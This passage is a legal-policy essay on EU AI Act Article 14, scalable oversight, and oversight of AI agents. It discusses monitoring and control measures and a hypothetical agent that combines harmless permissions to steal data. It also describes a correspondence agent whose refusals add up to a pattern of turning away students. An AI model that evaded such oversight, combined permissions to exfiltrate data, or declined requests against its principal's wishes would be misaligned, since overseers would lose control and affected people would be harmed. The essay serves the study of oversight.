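This argument does not depend on the exact figures from Wen and colleagues. Any reliable evidence that overseers catch fewer errors after a system undergoes a certain kind of training would support it. Article 9 also supports the argument because it puts design before other controls.

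Suppose the vendor can choose between two models for its tool. Model A makes 50 errors in 1,000 assessments, and recruiters catch 30% of them, which leaves 35. Model B makes 60 errors, but its reasoning is easier to follow and recruiters catch 60%, which leaves 24. If recruiters wrongly overturn the same number of correct assessments with either model, Model B is safer even though it is less accurate. A provider that looked only at the model's accuracy would choose Model A. Requiring effective oversight gives providers a reason to test the model and the overseer together.

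The rest of the sentence limits the argument by requiring that people be able to oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". Earlier decisions still count, since a provider has to design a stop button before anyone uses it. But the test applies to the system in use, so how the model company supervised its raters matters only through its effect on that system.

A provider can therefore deal with a model that was badly supervised in training without changing how it was trained. The vendor might exclude specialist posts from the tool's intended purpose, remove the persuasive written assessments, or require the bank to have an expert read the shortlist. If recruiters then caught enough errors, an authority would have no reason under Article 14 to object to the raters. A tool trained through debate would still fail Article 14 if its overseers missed most of its errors.

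The duty also falls on the vendor. It cannot redo the model company's training, but it can test several models with real recruiters and reject the worst. If the vendor fine-tunes a model itself, it has more control, so the argument that the duty applies to it is stronger.

Paragraph 4 is a further obstacle because its qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" does not guarantee that overseers will notice every error. An authority would probably have to show that the vendor knew, or should have known, that its training choices made errors harder to catch, and that a reasonable alternative existed. Article 14 does not apply yet, so no court has had to decide what "effectively" requires.

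### Overseeing agents before they act

AI agents raise another question about the words "in use", because some researchers want people to exercise much of their oversight before an agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot approve every small action without losing the benefit of using an agent, and that reviewing the overall pattern afterwards may come too late.

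Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. The research leader would never have approved this pattern, but no single refusal would have alerted her to it.

Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge first write down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. The agent works within these terms, and afterwards she reads the record of its actions and revises the terms. The research leader could add that requests for supervision take priority over interviews with journalists. If the bank's hiring tool were an agent that also arranged interviews, the recruiter could let it propose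 dates but require it to hand over any request for a disability adjustment.

According to Baum and colleagues, this fits the abilities in Article 14(4). Comparing the agent's record with the written terms helps with monitoring, and stating the terms as reasons helps with interpretation. Revisable terms and automatic handovers to a person help with overriding and stopping the agent. The deployer would write the terms as part of its duties under Article 26. If simply reacting to the agent's actions is not effective enough, the provider would have to build an agent that can follow the terms.

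Baum and colleagues name three ways to make an agent keep to the written terms: alignment, which shapes how the agent itself responds to reasons; restrictions inside its software; and restrictions around it, such as confining it to a closed environment. Alignment brings the proposal close to training, since a provider might train an agent partly so that people can oversee it. A provider might also rely more on the restrictions, and Baum and colleagues leave open which combination will work best.

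Oversight in advance does not extend the period of use back to training either. Baum and colleagues treat human oversight as something people do while a system is deployed, with the terms written at the start of each run. Unlike the recruiter who writes them, a rater who compared two answers during training a year earlier did not know the post, the applicants or the bank's policies, and had no authority over what the agent would do at the bank.

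Nannini and colleagues put more weight on oversight at the moment of action. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective during use, not just provided for at the design stage. The oversight needed depends on the remaining risk, so they do not demand approval for every action. But where an action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, they think later review is not enough, and the provider needs confirmation prompts or, where possible, an undo function. To avoid delays, the system could hold back only the steps that depend on the disputed action. For example, the bank's agent could wait for permission to send a rejection while it continued arranging interviews with other applicants.

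Although Nannini and colleagues see a link between training and oversight, they recommend putting constraints outside the model. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have access to read messages but not to send or delete them. This counts against the view that Article 14 requires a particular kind of training, since a provider can limit what an agent does without changing what it has learned.

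A dispute on the Commission's forum also concerns permissions. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post that promotes an open-source monitoring tool, argues that oversight must cover each action, because an agent that may read, export and delete data can steal it by combining three permissions that are harmless on their own. Wehrung replied that someone should first have to justify granting those permissions together. Both positions concern decisions about deploying a particular agent, not how its model learned.

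Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written terms and regular reviews can become a ritual that satisfies an auditor without controlling the agent. They also leave open whether a deployer that writes such terms might modify the system enough to become a provider under Article 25. The record of agents already in use makes them doubt that current systems can meet their conditions. They conclude that if effective oversight of high-risk agents requires these conditions, companies should postpone deployment until the conditions can be met.

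## Mistaken claims about what the law already requires

Article 14 and scalable oversight both involve people checking AI, which can easily lead readers to wrong conclusions about EU law. Each of the seven claims below is partly true. Some appear in print, at least in part, and the others are inferences a reader might draw.

### Claim 1: EU law already requires scalable oversight

It is a mistake to conclude from Article 14 that companies must use scalable oversight. The reasoning is that the article requires effective oversight, and people cannot effectively oversee a model that knows more than they do without the kind of help scalable oversight provides.

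Nobody seems to have published this argument, so it is an inference. The closest published claim is in Remy Wehrung's comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, where he describes AI monitoring agents as probably "the most scalable approach" to Article 14. He meant that they could handle volume, but such agents would not help anyone judge work they did not understand.

The last step of the argument fails because Article 14 lets the provider choose the means of oversight. For instance, the provider can restrict a hiring tool to jobs that recruiters understand.

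*Scaling AI Regulation*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance, is more accurate. The lawyer complains that policymakers cannot follow the discussion once somebody mentions scalable oversight, and that the Act does not require anyone to fund alignment research. The post also describes most of the Act's duties for developers as documentation, which understates the design requirements for high-risk systems.

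### Claim 2: Article 14 binds laboratories when they train frontier models

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) comes close to this claim, though the passage doesn't mention Article 14. It describes the Act as covering almost all aspects of AI development and use, then warns that "deployers", which it uses to mean the people who design, code, train and sell AI systems, face significant regulation even if they never use AI themselves. This is probably a slip, since the primer correctly explains a few lines earlier that providers make systems and deployers use them. But a mathematician who learned elsewhere that deployers must assign human overseers could conclude that she needs one for a training run.

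Article 14 sets duties for high-risk systems, and it is a mistake to treat a model as one. In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* points out that these duties do not apply to AI models. Laboratories that train the most capable models have separate duties under Article 55, but these can be given misleading labels. For example, a comparison table in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) puts the Code of Practice's monitoring and incident reporting in a row labelled "Oversight", although neither involves an overseer in the Article 14 sense.

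An AI laboratory comes under Article 14 if it sells its own high-risk system, such as a hiring tool. Even then, the duty concerns how people can oversee the tool while the customer is using it.

### Claim 3: A system that complies with Article 14 rests on a well-supervised model

Suppose a hospital buys a triage system with a CE marking. The purchasing manager knows that the Act requires effective human oversight and assumes that competent people checked the model's answers during training. This is also an inference, and a natural one for a buyer who has never heard of raters.

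The claim fails because the CE marking covers the system's compliance, while the supervision took place at another company, often before the system existed. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns the Act's technical requirements into 43 criteria that a computer can check, divides the documentation between the two companies. The model company publishes a summary of its training content. An organisation that builds on the model documents only the layers it controls, such as its fine-tuning and alignment data and the documents the system retrieves information from. The hospital could read all of this and still not know whether the people who rated the model's medical answers had any medical training.

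Companies further down the chain can do little about it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) say in *LAAF*, a review of accountability for products built on language models, that accountability most often breaks down at the boundary with the model company. A deployer can choose another model, negotiate contract terms or rely on what regulators demand of the model company, but has no authority over that company's work. They also point out that providers update models after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one that runs the following week.

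### Claim 4: Article 14 is impossible to meet because people cannot judge superhuman work

In Principle reports that critics of AI regulation regularly make this argument, and replies that people should have the final say because only they understand the wider context in which a system operates. That is a reason to want human oversight, but it does not show that oversight works, and it will become less convincing if models get better at understanding context.

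The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a milder and better argument. People stay competent through practice, and AI systems now do the work that used to give them that practice. Human experts score about 65% on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science. The best AI model scored 39% in late 2023 and about 94% in 2026. The article concludes that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that she can still tell when she should.

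That doesn't make Article 14 impossible to meet. A test score measures how well a model answers questions, not how well a person with the case file can check its answers. Several of the abilities in Article 14 also don't require judging difficult work. For example, a factory worker can see that a robot arm has left its permitted area without knowing how to program it.

How far the critics' point applies depends on the use.

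| Type of output | Example | Can the overseer judge a single output? | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees or conflicts with records | A system stops a benefit after misreading a payslip | Yes, given time | Correct the decision |
| Predicts a later event | A credit score | No, and an expert could not do so with certainty either | Correct false inputs and compare predictions with repayments |
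| Takes effect too quickly | Balancing an electricity grid | Not in time | Set limits beforehand and stop the system |
| Needs knowledge she lacks | Assessing applicants for a specialist post | No, but a specialist could | Bring in the specialist |
| Exceeds what any expert can judge | A diagnosis from patterns no radiologist can see | No | Require a confirming test or restrict the use |

Only the last row contains superhuman work in the strict sense. The other rows present real difficulties of time, staffing or prediction, some of which existed long before AI.

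*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14(4) assumes a form of control that is difficult to establish over AI agents in practice. People can easily understand most of an agent's individual steps, such as sending an email or deleting a file, so the difficulty comes from how many steps there are and how they combine.

Where the critics are right, the provider has to restrict the use or keep the product off the market, because the duty still applies when a product cannot meet it. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" does give the provider some flexibility.

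### Claim 5: Every competitor already bears the cost, so no laboratory loses by adopting scalable oversight

Anyone who believes that EU law requires scalable oversight could easily conclude, wrongly, that adopting it puts no laboratory at a competitive disadvantage, though nobody seems to have published this claim. Suppose two laboratories each spend €100 million on training, and debate, a scalable oversight method, would add 10%. If the law required debate, both would pay €110 million and neither would gain an advantage. Since it does not, a laboratory that adopts debate alone pays €10 million more than its rival.

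Even the duties that exist do not bind every competitor. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that the Act covers providers anywhere in the world that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market. It also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, but this rule mentions only systems, not models. A laboratory that keeps its model off the EU market may therefore have no duties under the Act, and one that sells there can decline to sign the Code of Practice.

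A laboratory might still benefit commercially for reasons unrelated to regulation. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, the model became slightly more accurate than with plain AI feedback, and a better model may earn back the extra cost. A legal requirement would not equalise costs perfectly either, because a large company could spread the work of building a debate system over many models, while a small one might build it for a single release.

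### Claim 6: The duty in Article 14 applies today

Chaturvedi and colleagues mistakenly write in their abstract that the Act's high-risk obligations "have applied since 2 August 2026", and they repeat the date in their account of the law. That was the original date, which the Omnibus postponed to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for products. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) also gives August 2026, but that was still the law when the paper came out in March.

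The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, so an author working from the 2024 text can quote the article correctly but give the wrong date. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) calls legal dates "perishable" and advises readers to check them against the Official Journal. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a September paper on penalties for failed oversight, gives the correct, postponed date.

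The wrong date could also mislead researchers. If someone compared how often recruiters overrode their hiring tools before and after August 2026, the duty could not have caused any change, because it had not started.

Despite the postponement, companies face legal risk before 2027. The EU's data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators do not accept a token human review and expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* also cites the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive entitles claimants to evidence and lets courts presume a defect or its causal role in some cases, including when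 technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient injured by an AI-controlled insulin pump might therefore have a claim well before Article 14 applies to the pump.

### Claim 7: EU law says nothing about training

People who reject the earlier claims may overcorrect and conclude that the Act ignores how companies make models. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, states that the Act "regulates by risk and use case – not technical architecture". This is a fair summary of how the Act sorts systems into risk classes, but a reader could mistake it for support for that conclusion.

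But the Act has rules on training data, on documenting training methods and on systemic risks that stem from a model's development. It does let companies choose how they supervise training, so the claim would be right if it were only about the supervision method. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues more precisely that the Code of Practice requires risk tiers and thresholds but gives too little practical guidance on turning them into effective risk management.

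### Why the two are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about what Article 14 requires comes from the phrase "human in the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that computer scientists use it both for a person who labels training examples and for a manager who can override a hiring recommendation. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) defines it as human intervention "at every stage of the AI lifecycle", which would include training. The same passage quotes Article 14, so a reader could easily assume that the article also applies to every stage.

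Baum and Laux propose a clearer test. A person is in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without her, as when the bank's tool cannot send an invitation until the recruiter clicks. She is on the loop if the system decides by default and she can step in, as when the tool sends invitations automatically and the recruiter can cancel them. They classify Article 14 oversight as a demanding form of on-the-loop oversight, because the overseer must also be prepared and able to intervene effectively. Their scheme covers only systems in operation, so it excludes a rater who compares answers before release. The closest case it includes is a person who reviews a system's logs every week and may order retraining.

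Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) overstate the law in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* when they write that governance frameworks require people who use high-risk systems to make the final decisions. Article 14 generally requires only that these people be able to override the system's output.

The Act's recitals add to the confusion. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* attributes a sentence about overseeing how systems function to Article 14, but the sentence comes from recital 73. It also mentions "the system's lifecycle", which readers can take to include training, whereas Article 14 itself refers to the period of use. Researchers also blur the distinction between training and use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method for use after deployment as a contribution to scalable oversight.

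People in both fields also worry that users trust AI too readily. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A recruiter and a rater can both make this mistake, but the remedies differ. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow users down at important moments, rotating overseers before they tire, and keeping up their skills. None of these would improve a training signal collected earlier.

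Sometimes one person does both jobs. When a programmer approves an agent's command, she prevents harm and authorises an action, and the company may also use her approval as training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight can reinforce itself through training. Better human oversight would then also improve the training signal, though Article 14 would apply only if the agent were a high-risk system.

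### What a rule requiring scalable oversight would have to specify

Some people have already asked for more than paperwork. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a forum post about a Commission consultation, suggests that the Code could include commitments to research on how models work internally, continuous monitoring and control after deployment. It also asks how fine-tuning on human feedback might create hidden alignment risks. A rule requiring scalable oversight would have to go further and settle at least five questions.

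Legislators would first have to decide which models it covers. Whether Article 14 applies depends on how a system is used, but a model in training may not have a particular use yet. The existing computing threshold is easy to apply but doesn't reliably show whether people can judge a model's work. Raters may be unable to judge the work of a small model that designs molecules, while a much larger model may learn mostly from mathematics problems with known answers. The European Commission already accepts that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated as having systemic risk, so legislators could use capabilities as a criterion. They would then need a way to find the tasks on which a company's judges are unreliable.

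The rule would also have to specify which stage of a model's development it covers. If it covered preference training before release, legislators would have to narrow the Act's exclusion for research and development. If it covered only released models, a company could finish most of the relevant training before the duty began. Legislators would have to decide separately whether to cover updates that use customers' approvals as training data.

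The rule should bind the company that turns verdicts into a training signal, including a vendor that fine-tunes a model it bought. That company should remain responsible if it hires another firm to supply the raters. Article 26 shows why the rule should state the duty outright. *In Principle* points out that no provision expressly tells deployers to oversee high-risk systems. It concludes that the duty exists only by reading several articles and recitals together, and it drafts the missing sentence.

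The test would be the hardest part to write. The word "effective" in Article 14 is already difficult to interpret, and Sterz and colleagues argue that courts need a comprehensible definition to apply it uniformly. A court dealing with superhuman work could not simply ask an expert whether the judges were right. The rule could instead require a test on tasks with known answers and limit the share of wrong answers the judges may approve, even with help. If the limit is 20% and judges approve 30 of 200 wrong answers (15%), the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is almost exactly 20%, so they would barely pass. At the 11 minutes per verdict that Rahman and colleagues measured, the 200 verdicts would take about 37 hours.

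A second limit would have to cap how often judges reject right answers, or a judge who rejected everything would pass. The larger weakness is that the tests would use tasks with known answers, while the tasks that matter have none. The rule could require tests with judges who are progressively weaker relative to the model, to show how quickly their accuracy falls, but it would still depend on extrapolating from the test tasks to the ones that matter.

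Finally, the rule would have to specify what evidence counts. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) warns that adding documents to a process the provider controls does not necessarily amount to independent verification. An authority would need a sample of the actual questions, answers and verdicts, and its own judges to judge some of the answers again. *Article 14 at runtime* argues that evidence of human oversight must exist for every consequential action, but for training, the pattern across thousands of verdicts would matter more than any single verdict.

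*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* considers another kind of assurance for Article 14, a commitment whose cost to the company depends on the outcome, and argues that it is worth no more than a court will enforce. Such a commitment might work for an insulin pump, since an overdose eventually becomes obvious, but it would work badly for errors that nobody recognises, which scalable oversight is supposed to address.

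Legislators would also need to decide what happens when no known method passes the test. The Act bars the sale of high-risk systems that people cannot effectively oversee. For a model in training, the equivalent rule could ban its release, halt training on the tasks concerned, or allow training to continue under close monitoring.
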